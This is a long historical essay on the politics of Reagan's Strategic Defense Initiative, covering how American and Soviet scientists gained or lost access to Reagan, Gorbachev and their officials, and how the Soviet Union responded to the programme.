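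The premise also applies to the physicists who supported SDI. In October 1985 Keyworth and Herbert Meyer, a CIA official, wrote a paper on the programme for the CIA's director, William Casey. The Office of the Historian's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* quotes Meyer's covering note, in which he explained that they had left out a paragraph on technology because it would distract the reader. "Our basic point," he wrote, "is that this is a political proposal." Shultz could fairly have answered that Keyworth spoke with the president's authority and did not need that of physics, but this answer would not cover outside supporters such as Jastrow.

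Shultz concluded from these premises that scientists should not expect special authority outside science, although as citizens they had every right to join the debate. His conclusion follows, and it gives officials a good reason to discount the UCS charge that SDI was morally repugnant, but no reason to discount a calculation of how easily the Soviet Union could destroy a satellite.

The aide spoke less carefully, saying that people in the Oval Office compared such scientists to a baseball hero who "boosts a brand of breakfast food" and who may be the best at his game but is no expert on nutrition. The comparison fits a Nobel laureate in chemistry who signed an appeal about space weapons. It fits Garwin less well, because he had relevant expertise when he spoke about lasers. And unlike a ballplayer paid for an endorsement, the scientists who later signed the campus pledge were turning down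 money.

Shultz first accused the scientists of straying beyond their competence, then questioned their motives as well when he turned to SDI. He said the vehemence of some criticism seemed to come less from doubts about feasibility than from "the passionate defense of orthodox doctrine". That doctrine was mutual assured destruction, which Shultz himself had defended in a paper for Reagan little more than a year earlier.

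### The Hicks affair

Hicks had worked for the aircraft company Northrop for 24 years before joining the Pentagon. At his confirmation hearing on 25 July 1985, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him about campus critics of defence programmes. He answered that he was not particularly interested in giving money to a place where someone was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". According to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies*, nobody mentioned SDI in the exchange. But the campus boycott was then about two months old, and many people took the remark as a warning that only supporters of SDI should apply for Pentagon grants.

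The following April, *Science* published an interview in which the reporter R. Jeffrey Smith asked Hicks whether he really meant that only people who agreed with the Pentagon should get its money. "Absolutely," Hicks said. He said that scientists were "free to keep their mouths shut", that he was "also free not to give the money", and that he had "a tough time with disloyalty". He said the United States was facing a power that "would like to soak us up", and he wanted his money to go to people who felt the same urgency about it as he did.

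Hicks also qualified nearly everything he said. He would not necessarily cut off institutions that employed critics, and he pointed out that MIT received a great deal of Pentagon money despite its faculty's opposition. He said there was "no edict" and "no regulation". If someone convinced him that a critic's work was vital, he would probably let the grant go through. But he saw no reason to help critics whose work was not vital, since they had made things harder for the Pentagon.

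Hicks was angriest with computer scientists who depended on Pentagon funds and doubted that anyone could write reliable software for SDI. They had given a technical opinion in their own field, which by Shultz's standard was exactly what scientists should do, but Hicks wanted the freedom to stop their funding. He treated them as people who had failed to take their country's side, though he did not accuse them of working for Moscow. This may have been worse for them in practice than a charge of poor judgement, because they could not have answered it with better calculations.

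The White House did not defend Hicks. An official there called him "a loose cannon" and said he had been told after his confirmation hearing to stick to his prepared text. The official may have been complaining more about Hicks's indiscretion than about his opinion. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, wrote to Weinberger calling for Hicks's resignation and describing his position as "government repression of academic freedom and scientific inquiry". Philip Anderson wrote to *The Wall Street Journal* of his "incredulity".

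Drell, president of the American Physical Society that year, found it "chilling" that loyalty to Pentagon programmes might become a test for basic research. He noted that the Pentagon controlled about three quarters of federally supported research and development. Most of that money paid for developing weapons, so university physicists depended on the Pentagon less than the figure suggests. But computer science had few other sponsors of comparable size, so Hicks's advice to get the money "someplace else" would have been hard to follow.

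Hicks partly backed down. A Pentagon spokesman said Hicks had given a "hypothetical opinion, not department policy". In a letter that *Science* printed on 6 June 1986, Hicks wrote that the department applied no political "litmus tests" and that controversy was good for research. But he repeated, as a personal view, that he was not enthusiastic about subsidising outspoken critics.

Weinberger took the same line with Proxmire, writing that these were Hicks's personal views and that defence officials were also entitled to freedom of expression. He added that he saw "significant ethical considerations" for people who took the Pentagon's money and attacked it. His deputy, William Howard Taft IV, also thought Hicks had a right to talk tough to critics who wanted funds, as did many others at the Pentagon. Its leaders disowned a loyalty test as policy but shared some of the resentment behind it.

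After writing to *Science*, Hicks told a staff meeting that he would leave later that summer. He had reasons to leave besides his dispute with the scientists. The previous year he had fought with James Wade, the assistant secretary for acquisition, over their responsibilities, until Taft settled the matter by taking over some of them himself. In May 1986 Hicks asked for a new post in charge of all acquisition, and Weinberger told him that someone else would get it.

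### Whether critics lost grants or clearances

Physics Today named no scientist who had lost a grant because of Hicks, but that is only weak evidence that nobody did. SDIO said it could fund about a tenth of the university proposals it received, so a manager who disliked a critic could have rejected his proposal and given an ordinary-sounding reason, and the critic would never have known. A proper test would compare how often signers and non-signers with similar records won Pentagon grants before and after 1985.

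Physics Today's *Keyworth*, a December 1985 interview with the departing science adviser, reports that federal money for basic research rose by 56 per cent during his tenure, to $8 billion in fiscal 1986, or by 26 per cent after inflation. More than half went to universities, and physics was among the favoured fields, so the administration plainly had nothing against physics as such. But Reagan had sent Congress his fiscal 1986 budget before the boycott started, so the figures cannot show how officials reacted to it.

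The evidence on clearances is thin, but it also suggests that officials did not punish scientists for opposing SDI. SDIO gave the Physical Society's study group classified briefings after thousands of physicists had signed the pledge. Most of those who lost posts had resigned, as Parnas and Woodruff did. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*, Ruquist (1988) describes leaving a large SDI contractor in February 1987 "to be free to publicly criticize SDI". The decision profoundly affected his family and career, but no official imposed those consequences.

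Officials could also stop believing a critic, which would leave few traces. In *The Price of Truth and Beauty*, the physicist Hairston (1986) claimed that the military had at first discounted research on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, because several of the researchers were known supporters of arms control. By his account, the military took the idea seriously only after a Pentagon-funded study reached the same result. Hairston named no officer who had reasoned this way, and a second study could reasonably make anyone more confident. Still, his account resembles SDIO's readiness to accept from its own analyst, Cunningham, what it had disputed when outsiders said it.

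### The nuclear freeze and the White House files

The White House's most clearly partisan judgement was about a different group, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, a coalition of peace, church and civic groups that wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes in August 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

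McFarlane, then deputy to National Security Advisor William Clark, told an interviewer quoted in Boston Review that he had considered the freeze "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". He chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. He told them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days, spread over the country's 14 main media markets. In each city they were to speak to a college, a civic group and two radio or talk-show audiences. The appearances continued from spring 1982 until about spring 1983.

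In *The SDI*, Santese (2023) found from the administration's documents that the group wanted to reach worried citizens before they became activists. She also found that Reagan red-baited the freeze campaign, portraying it as pro-Soviet, Soviet-led or infiltrated. In November 1982 he said that "Soviet agents" had instigated it. Officials therefore associated the freeze with both the Democrats and Moscow. The Democratic Party did support a freeze, although the Senate resolution had a Republican co-sponsor, Mark Hatfield.

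It is harder to show that the officials put the scientists in the same category. McFarlane mentioned no scientists in the interview. UCS had endorsed a freeze, so an official who wanted a connection could easily have found one. Keyworth came closest when he complained in his interview about "hordes of people who have been vocal antinuclear advocates" and who, he said, had suddenly started defending mutual assured destruction solely to keep things as they were.

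Keyworth named nobody and was talking about resistance to SDI in general, including inside the bureaucracy. His remark would have been unfair as a description of Garwin or Bethe, who had supported the ABM Treaty for more than a decade. The treaty's logic was that each side could safely limit its missiles if the other had no shield. But Keyworth had evidently come to see the critics as a single group. He told a meeting of the Physical Society that its members' militancy against SDI was "strangely dogmatic", and he remembered "personal confrontations and rotten eggs". His successor, William Graham, whose words Fisher quoted, asked in 1987 for "a more reasoned discourse".

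SDI was useful against the nuclear freeze movement. The House opened its debate on a new freeze resolution on 16 March 1983, and Reagan gave his SDI speech a week later. Santese thinks Reagan was trying to regain control of the nuclear debate. In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Shultz writes that the speech supplied "a potent argument" against the movement, because many Americans preferred a shield to a freeze. An official using SDI to beat the freeze had an obvious reason to see SDI's scientific critics as helping the movement, whatever they intended. This inference is plausible, but it needs support from a memorandum or a recollection that names the scientists.

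The files of Max Green, the White House aide who collected papers on the dispute over Jastrow, contain nothing so blunt. A list of clippings in the Reagan Library includes an article from the peace movement's *Sane World* alongside pieces by supporters of missile defence. The library also holds a press report in which Livermore weapons scientists warned that SDI might force the United States to build heavier and more powerful warheads. One of them, Robert Perret, the head of the laboratory's systems analysis section, spoke under his own name.

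In a November 1986 letter, now in the Reagan Library, the Scientists' Institute for Public Information thanked Green for helping it secure William Tobey, of the National Security Council staff, for a symposium in Madison on SDI and its alternatives. The White House was willing to argue with sceptical scientists in public, though this is not evidence that it sought their advice. Green dealt with outside groups, so any records of decisions about grants or clearances are probably in other people's files.

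### Who was consulted before the speech

The order of events does not fit well with the idea that the scientists lost their access because they opposed SDI. If that were the reason, they should have had access before March 1983 and lost it afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Teller briefs Reagan, the new governor of California, on using nuclear explosives against missiles |
| July 1979 | Reagan learns at the air defence headquarters in Colorado that the United States cannot stop a single missile |
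| September 1981 | A small group, at times including Teller and Keyworth, begins meeting secretly in the White House |
| 11 February 1983 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage Reagan to pursue missile defence |
| 19 March 1983 | McFarlane shows Keyworth the draft speech |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan gives the speech |
| April 1983 | Reagan orders the technical and policy studies |
| March 1984 | UCS publishes its first critique |
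| Early 1985 | Shultz gives his speech about scientists |
| May to July 1985 | The UCS appeal and the campus pledge begin; Hicks testifies |

Teller helped convince Reagan that a defence was possible. Shultz writes that Teller "kept pushing" the idea after 1981, and Physics Today reported in December 1983 that Reagan had acted largely on his own, with some prompting from Teller. But Reagan then asked for a different kind of defence from the one Teller wanted. Teller's X-ray laser needed a nuclear explosion, and according to Shultz, Reagan was unwilling to accept that because he was uneasy about nuclear weapons.

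Accounts of Keyworth's part in the speech conflict. He claimed to have helped prepare it and its technical basis. Colonel Gil Rye, who worked on the speech at the National Security Council, recalled in SpaceNews that McFarlane showed Keyworth the text only four days beforehand and asked him to win over the scientific community, especially Teller. Both accounts may be right. Keyworth had discussed missile defence for some time, but he seems to have learned very late that Reagan was about to announce it. By then he had little to decide except whether to support it.

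Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* reports that Keyworth had set up a panel of the White House Science Council to look at the possibilities, and that its recommendations were "lukewarm". Reagan received this cautious advice and went ahead anyway. Although the White House had chosen these scientists and they gave their advice in private, they fared little better than the outsiders.

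Reagan told the public that he had consulted his advisers carefully, "including the Joint Chiefs of Staff". The Joint Chiefs' official history records that they had told him a defence might be feasible in the next century. Shultz remembers their answer as more encouraging, but adds that the timing of the announcement and some of the sweeping language in the early drafts surprised them. It seems that the Joint Chiefs recommended research and Reagan turned this into a promise.

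The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Reagan had avoided the normal channels because he expected his own experts to reject the idea. Rye recalled that the secrecy also came from a fear of leaks and of political pressure from inside the administration. Several scientists came to dinner at the White House on the night of the speech, when it was too late for them to change it. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which defends the programme, notes that more than 50 scientists and other experts joined the technical study a month later. They were to work out how to pursue the president's goal.

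Reagan shut out sceptics of missile defence, as well as his Secretary of State, before there was a programme for the sceptics to oppose. What the Union of Concerned Scientists and the boycotters did in 1984 and 1985 therefore cannot explain why he shut them out.

Scientists may have lost their best route to the president a decade before SDI, by publicly opposing earlier presidential plans. From 1957 presidents had a Science Advisory Committee of eminent outsiders. Hoddeson (2002), in *Citizen of Science*, describes how around 1960 it met twice a month next to the White House and sent the president reports on missiles, nuclear testing and other subjects. The chemist Glenn Seaborg said of President Eisenhower, "We met with him and he took us seriously." President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. One reason usually given is that he resented members who had publicly opposed his plans for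 missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Garwin, who was on the committee, had testified against the airliner.

Relations were also strained in Reagan's first two years, for reasons unrelated to missile defence. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences gave Keyworth a hostile reception and organised an embarrassing review of the administration's cuts to civilian research. In 1982 the administration suddenly asked three senior officials of the National Science Foundation to resign when Reagan appointed a physicist from Los Alamos to run it. Some scientists and members of Congress called this political, but the new director insisted that he was entitled to choose his own team. The budget quarrel ended quickly, and within a year the Academy's president, Frank Press, was praising Keyworth for fighting for basic research, so relations could recover from a public attack on the administration.

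Keyworth changed the science adviser's job. His predecessors had mostly conveyed scientists' views to the White House, but he considered himself a member of the president's team. In his last year, he spent between half and four fifths of a typical week explaining and promoting SDI. When Physics Today's interviewer suggested that he had become a promoter of policy, he said, "The criticism is just." He added that he would have left if he had thought the president's programme was wrong. Physicists who wanted Reagan to hear the case against SDI therefore could not expect much help from him.

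Some scientists still met the president. Keyworth and the White House chief of staff, Donald Regan, arranged private lunches for him, first with Nobel laureates and later with research leaders such as Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Labs, who also chaired a White House panel on SDI. Keyworth asked the guests to describe where their fields were heading and not to lobby. Under that rule, critics could not have argued against SDI at the lunches, though perhaps more of them would have received invitations if they had kept quiet.

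### Sceptics who kept their access

Several sceptics never lost their access to the administration, and they used it with mixed success. In the autumn of 1983, Yonas gave a briefing on SDI to the Scowcroft Commission, which advised Reagan on how to make American missiles survive a Soviet attack. Yonas remembers the commission as "dead set against any sort of missile defense". Harold Brown told him that only mutual assured destruction would credibly deter an attack. SDI still began a few weeks later, although the commission reported to the president and had every qualification that Shultz found lacking in the scientists.

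Shultz had little more success with Reagan, although he could see him whenever he needed to. Before the Reykjavik summit, he advised the president to trade away parts of SDI that the United States did not yet have. He described this as giving the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and letting them think it was the overcoat. Reagan refused the limits that Gorbachev demanded.

After Reykjavik the Joint Chiefs held up another of Reagan's ideas. He could announce a research programme despite everyone's objections, but he needed the military's support to give up its missiles. In November 1986 he ordered the Joint Chiefs to study how to eliminate all long-range ballistic missiles within ten years. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes a meeting on 19 December where they took turns listing the drawbacks. The army's chief of staff estimated that modernising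 his ground forces faster would cost $180 billion. Reagan insisted he was serious. In April 1987 the Joint Chiefs reported that the country could eliminate the missiles without more risk or without more cost, but not both. The National Security Advisor, Frank Carlucci, advised Reagan to drop the studies until Moscow moved.

Paul Nitze probably achieved the most on SDI itself. He was the administration's senior arms control adviser and had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, and Wilson describes him as dubious about SDI. Around the end of 1984 he proposed a "strategic concept" in three phases. For about ten years the United States and the Soviet Union would make deep cuts in their missiles while research continued. They would then move gradually towards defences, if these proved practical, and might eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. Reagan could accept this because he shared its final goal,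 and Nitze could accept it because it put arms reductions first and postponed any deployment.

In a speech on 20 February 1985, Nitze added that the United States should deploy a defence only if it was survivable and "cost effective at the margin", the two tests that the Cornell institute later put to Academy members. A vulnerable defence would tempt the Soviet Union to strike first, and one that cost more to expand than to overcome would lead it to build more missiles. The administration adopted both tests.

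Bethe, Garwin and their colleagues had been making the same two points against SDI for a year. There is no evidence that Nitze got them from the critics, and both were familiar from older arguments about missile defence. But he made them official conditions, which the critics had not managed to do. He had the advantage of working inside the government, and he presented the conditions as a way to carry out the president's programme responsibly. Physicists who used the same points to argue that the programme was a mistake were asking Reagan to concede much more.

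Nitze kept his influence in the autumn of 1985, when the administration fought over the ABM Treaty. The State Department's records include his memoranda to McFarlane and Shultz from those months. In a directive signed on 11 October, Reagan called the broad interpretation of the treaty justified but kept SDI within the narrower one for the time being. Shultz and Nitze had wanted such an outcome, but the memoranda alone do not show how much Nitze contributed to it.

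In return for this access, he publicly defended positions that the critics thought indefensible, including the broad interpretation, which Pugwash's committee called "phony". His two tests never stopped anything while Reagan was president, because no SDI defence came close enough to deployment for anyone to apply them.

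## Soviet archives and memoirs on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

Yevgeny Velikhov had access to Gorbachev because of his weapons work and his years of private advice to earlier Soviet leaders, but it gave him less influence over policy than the common account suggests. His clearest success was getting American seismologists close to the Soviet nuclear test site over the military's objections. In 1985 the government approved a large missile defence programme despite his sceptical report, and it took two more years to settle on the cheaper course he preferred. Gorbachev stopped making all missile reductions depend on SDI after the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from exile, had publicly urged him to do so. Velikhov had argued against Sakharov in public.

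### Where Velikhov's access came from

Velikhov, a plasma physicist, led the Soviet fusion programme and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he told the sociologist Metta Spencer that he had begun advising the government on nuclear arms control under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, and had worked on tactical laser weapons. In 1978 or 1979 the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey tried to persuade Brezhnev to build a shield of interceptors in space. The government asked Velikhov to examine the plan, and he and his colleagues "found all the holes in it" and stopped the work.

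Velikhov was recalling his own success nearly 20 years later, but the background is consistent with his account. Podvig notes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviet Union ended Terra-3, a large programme of missile defence lasers, in 1978 because the lasers could not stop a warhead. Podvig's main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev kept copies of official documents and took notes at the time, so his papers are more reliable than memoirs on what the government approved and when. They are a poor guide to private conversations, where Velikhov says he did some of his most important work.

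Velikhov also had "very good relations" with Andropov, and late in 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked him to lead a study of SDI. So Gorbachev inherited an adviser whom his predecessors had trusted with military secrets. Gorbachev never gave him an official post, and Velikhov told Spencer that they lost contact in Gorbachev's last two years in power, when Gorbachev "went to the right".

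Velikhov's access survived at least one serious technical mistake. According to a note to the interview by Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked closely with him, Velikhov at first believed a false claim that instruments could detect nuclear warheads from kilometres away, and he repeated it to Gorbachev. UCS's mistake about laser satellites was no worse, but it was public, so supporters of SDI could quote it for years.

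### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

Velikhov chaired the Soviet counterpart to the US National Academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control, and he knew many of the American critics through it. The two groups met twice a year. In March 1983 they were in Washington discussing anti-satellite weapons, and Velikhov says he told the Americans to expect a proposal for a shield in space and they answered that it would never happen.

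The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, was in the same delegation. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roald Sagdeev, 1987* (1987), he recalls learning of Reagan's speech from newspapers on the flight home. He and his colleagues realised they had enough specialists on the plane to write an assessment, and they had a first draft by the summer.

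The Committee of Soviet Scientists, which Velikhov founded that year, published a version of it in 1984. He told Spencer that he had set up the Committee because the Federation of American Scientists and UCS did not want to deal with the official Academy. The Committee was barely separate from the Academy, since Velikhov was one of the Academy's vice presidents. Von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, and Jeremy Stone, its president, began talks with Velikhov's group in November 1983. Von Hippel (2017) recounts in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that they learned only after Gorbachev came to power that Velikhov and his colleagues had been advising him. Through Velikhov's group, American critics of SDI now had more direct access to Gorbachev than to Reagan.

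These contacts had already produced a result under Andropov. Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan had joined an appeal, drafted before Reagan's speech, for a ban on space weapons. According to Velikhov, Garwin also wrote to Andropov to outline a treaty. Velikhov raised the idea with General Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff, and in August 1983 Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. Podvig confirms part of this story and sees the moratorium as a reaction to the scientists' efforts and an extension of earlier Soviet proposals. The moratorium also suited Moscow, whose own anti-satellite weapon was already in service.

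Velikhov also appeared at a Washington forum hosted by Senator Edward Kennedy, a prominent Democrat and supporter of the nuclear freeze. Any Reagan officials who noticed the forum would have seen an adviser to the Soviet leadership appearing as a Democratic senator's guest and agreeing with American opponents of SDI. No Reagan official is known to have held the forum against the American scientists, so any effect on their standing is speculative.

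Officials had better reasons to be wary of Velikhov himself. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), he repeated his government's claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for observing objects in space. In 1997 he called this explanation "nonsense" and said that Moscow should have admitted to building a warning radar. He also said in the 1986 interview that the Soviet Union had no powerful interests pushing for new weapons because it had no private arms industry, although Soviet weapons ministries had overridden him on missile defence the year before.

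But on the physics of SDI, Velikhov seems to have said much the same at home and abroad. Podvig considers it almost certain that Velikhov's secret report for the government reached nearly the same conclusions as the Committee's public ones. An American who discounted everything Velikhov said because he spoke for Moscow would have rejected good technical analysis along with the official line on the radar.

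### The symmetric response of 1985

The Soviet Union could answer SDI by building its own shield, which Soviet officials called the symmetric response, or by preparing cheaper ways to defeat the American one, which they called the asymmetric response. Sagdeev's group told the government not to copy SDI and to have countermeasures ready in case the United States deployed it. In his American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Sagdeev said that the orbiting stations would be few and fragile, and that the Soviet Union would know their paths well in advance. It could attack them with rockets or lasers, and would need far fewer of these than the Americans would need to cover the whole sky.

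Velikhov's official study also supported this view. His commission, which included officers and representatives of the defence industry, concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. He compared its report, which was still classified in 1997, to the one Ashton Carter wrote for Congress.

According to Velikhov, Gorbachev "caught on" and chose the asymmetric response. But Podvig found that on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved a response much closer to a symmetric one. It ordered two large research programmes to provide, by 1995, the technology for a layered missile defence based partly in space. Neither the Soviet leadership nor Reagan had committed to deploying a missile defence at that point.

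| Programme | Approved | Contents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defences, above all around Moscow | Work slowed from 1987; interceptors went in around Moscow from 1990 to 1992 |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Research on space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons, and nearly every existing Soviet launcher and satellite project | No sign of beam weapon work after 1987; one ground-based anti-satellite interceptor flew in 1990 |
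| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | Ways for missiles to get past a defence | Remained a contingency plan |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | 1987 | Weapons against SDI satellites, and better warning and tracking | One upgraded weapon entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

The scientists lost in 1985 mainly because only the weapons ministries had a plan. The ministries had welcomed SDI as a chance to get money for their own projects, many of which dated from the 1970s. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would make a nuclear war more likely, but the ministries did not normally consider such questions. Even the sceptical internal studies recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the ministries.

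Velikhov's account matches the documents on this point. He told Spencer that the party leadership and the defence and foreign ministers believed the Americans were so far ahead that they would build the shield in any case. They pressed this view on Gorbachev, and Velikhov, who had no obvious reason to invent a defeat, said, "I was not strong enough to counteract it."

The best-known product of the 1985 decision was Skif-DM, an 80-ton spacecraft for testing parts of an orbiting laser weapon. The leadership wanted it to fly in 1986, before a real weapon could be ready, so the builders gave it a low-power laser for aiming and targets to track. After Reykjavik these experiments became an embarrassment, because Gorbachev was asking Reagan to keep such tests out of space. Officials cancelled most of them in February 1987. The spacecraft was launched in May without them and failed to reach orbit,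 and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

### The turn to countermeasures

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures, and they presented their plans in July 1987. Designers considered replacing the single second stage of the heavy SS-18 missile with eight separate ones, so that a defence would face eight rising targets soon after launch. They also studied faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings and missiles that spun so that a laser could not heat one spot for long.

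Countermeasures were much cheaper than a shield. Soviet planners expected Kontseptsiya-R to cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000, though the second comparison exaggerates the saving because SK-1000 included many launchers and satellites unrelated to SDI. Gorbachev liked the general argument and wrote in his 1987 book *Perestroika* that "a tenth of the US investments would be enough" to defeat SDI.

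Von Hippel credits Velikhov's group with convincing Gorbachev to answer SDI with countermeasures, and they may well have done so. But others had the same idea. The Soviet armed forces had studied SDI themselves, some of the countermeasure projects dated from 1984 or earlier, and UCS and Carter had published similar lists of countermeasures in the United States. Podvig attributes the change in policy to better technical assessments and to the revival of arms talks, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want an inexpensive response that would not obstruct an agreement. Velikhov's group had recommended countermeasures since 1983, but Gorbachev made them the main policy only once they also suited his diplomacy.

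The scientists' later statements understate what the Soviet Union tried to do. Velikhov told Spencer, "We don't spend any money on Star Wars." In December 1987 Sagdeev dismissed the idea that the Russians were doing the same thing as the Americans. By then the beam weapon work had apparently stopped, but the government had approved it only two and a half years earlier. Sagdeev may not have known the details, or may not have been free to discuss them on American television.

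However, Velikhov was nearly right about the money. Podvig found that the most expensive projects in the 1985 programmes had begun before SDI and that most of the others never got beyond research on paper. He doubts that the Soviet response put any measurable strain on the economy, which undercuts the popular claim that Reagan's programme bankrupted the Soviet Union. In Podvig's view, SDI mostly hindered arms reductions and strengthened those in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race.

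### Soviet fears of SDI as an offensive weapon

Shostal, the American diplomat in Hamburg, had suspected that the Soviets had an unstated worry about a shield that their own physicists expected to fail. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, identifies one worry behind their opposition, though the Soviets had stated it repeatedly. They feared that lasers in orbit could attack targets on the ground almost instantly and without warning, which is why their negotiators called SDI "space-strike weapons."

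Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that behind the talk of defence the United States was developing "a new strategic offensive weapon", and that it made no difference whether a disarming first strike came from missiles or lasers. The fear had some technical basis. That May, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, two American defence analysts, had calculated that a laser system powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire, taking minutes for each.

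The Soviet scientists contributed to this fear. Westwick found that Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin, who led the Committee's study, had warned in their 1983 draft that a space-based system could serve "as a direct weapon of attack". The published version had a chapter on the subject. The group told Soviet leaders not to worry about SDI as a shield, but this warning gave them another reason to worry about it. Sagdeev played down the danger in his 1987 interview, saying that such attacks were technically possible but inefficient. He compared a country that relied on fragile stations in orbit to someone throwing stones from a glass house.

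The fear of orbiting lasers helps explain why Gorbachev could believe his physicists about the shield and still object to the programme. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Westwick does not claim that fear of the lasers was the only Soviet motive. Soviet leaders also worried that even a leaky shield might stop a weakened Soviet retaliation, felt betrayed over the ABM Treaty and had great faith in American engineers. Some of the people who spread the fear of lasers also stood to gain from it, since the weapons ministries wanted to build battle stations of their own.

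Nitze told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced", and the State Department asked the National Academy's arms control committee for advice. In March 1986, two years after UCS's first critique and nearly a year after its newspaper advertisement, Garwin briefed the department on the question with the physicists Richard Muller and Charles Townes. Garwin, one of SDI's best-known public opponents, was thus still advising part of the Reagan administration on SDI, though through a committee that ran no campaigns.

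His advice was also useful to the administration. He and his colleagues judged that lasers in orbit could blind people or damage parked aircraft but would be far less effective than nuclear weapons. They concluded that American negotiators could credibly deny any offensive purpose. At Reykjavik Reagan told Gorbachev much the same thing, adding that no weapon was faster or more reliable than a ballistic missile. This did not reassure Gorbachev, who had objected to what the weapons could do, regardless of what Washington intended.

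### The test moratorium and the American seismographs

In August 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, whether or not the United States did the same. Von Hippel describes this as Gorbachev's first move in arms control but does not say that Velikhov's group proposed it. Velikhov's known contribution was to find a way for Americans to check that testing had stopped.

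Opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. Edward Teller had suggested that a country could muffle an underground explosion so that distant instruments would miss it. Velikhov responded by proposing to put instruments much closer. He discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Akhromeyev, then presented it at a seminar in Copenhagen. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy reached an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and in July the council's scientists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up seismographs near the Semipalatinsk test site.

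Velikhov did not yet have final permission. Several senior officials insisted that Soviet scientists should first get the same access to the American test site in Nevada. The defence ministry objected that 300 kilometres was too close to the Soviet test site, and Velikhov recalls talk of "high treason". He thought demanding equal access was a mistake because, he told Spencer, "We are working against them." He seems to have meant that the project would undermine the American government's case for testing. The visiting Americans had their own reasons for wanting a test ban, but an official in Washington could have taken such a remark as proof that they were helping Moscow.

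The Politburo considered the proposal at a tense meeting that began with a discussion of the Chernobyl disaster. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, had promised Velikhov his support, but the Politburo decided the proposal needed more study. Velikhov waited until the others had left and asked Gorbachev what to do, since the Americans were already in Kazakhstan. Gorbachev told him, "Okay, you follow the discussion." Velikhov took this as permission and went ahead.

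The best evidence that Velikhov's access mattered is that he could stay behind after a Politburo meeting, get an ambiguous answer from Gorbachev and act on it against the defence ministry's wishes. Gorbachev had not overruled anyone, and he could presumably have blamed Velikhov if the project had gone wrong. Velikhov is the only source for this conversation. But the Americans did install their instruments in 1986, and it is hard to see how they could have done so if Gorbachev had objected.

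Velikhov also describes how he got a request to Reagan. Two years after the work in Kazakhstan began, Soviet scientists still had no permission to measure in Nevada. When Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, visited Moscow, Velikhov teased him that Reagan's State Department was blocking a private initiative. Wick told him to write to the president and delivered the letter, and permission followed. The measurements showed that seismic waves faded about twice as fast in the soft ground of Nevada as in the hard rock of Kazakhstan. Velikhov argued that this difference was why the Reagan administration had wrongly suspected Soviet tests of exceeding the agreed limit of 150 kilotons.

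### Reykjavik and untying the package

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev tied all his proposed missile reductions to limits on SDI in a single package. Velikhov was there but "not on the high level", as he said soon afterwards in his American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview. He worked through the night with the experts who tried to turn the leaders' discussions into agreed terms.

In February 1987 Velikhov and von Hippel organised an international scientists' forum on nuclear disarmament in Moscow. Three days before it opened, von Hippel and Stone visited Sakharov in his apartment. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and pursue arms reductions, and Sakharov replied that he had been thinking along the same lines.

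Sakharov later gave *Time* magazine a lightly edited text of his speeches at the forum. He dismissed SDI as a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He cited much the same countermeasures as the American critics. Unlike many opponents of SDI, he did not fear that the shield could stop a weakened Soviet retaliation, because he thought nearly all of those countermeasures would work even then.

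Sakharov then considered the worst case for Moscow, in which it reduced its missiles and the United States deployed SDI anyway. He thought this very unlikely, since Congress would probably refuse and SDI would become less popular once disarmament began. But if it did happen, the Soviet Union could halt the reductions, build mobile missiles and attack the satellites. He estimated that this would cost about as much as continuing the arms race under the package. By insisting on the package, Moscow was choosing a certain arms race to avoid one that might never come. The argument is strong if the Soviet Union could rebuild its forces as fast as the Americans could launch a shield, but Sakharov did not show that it could.

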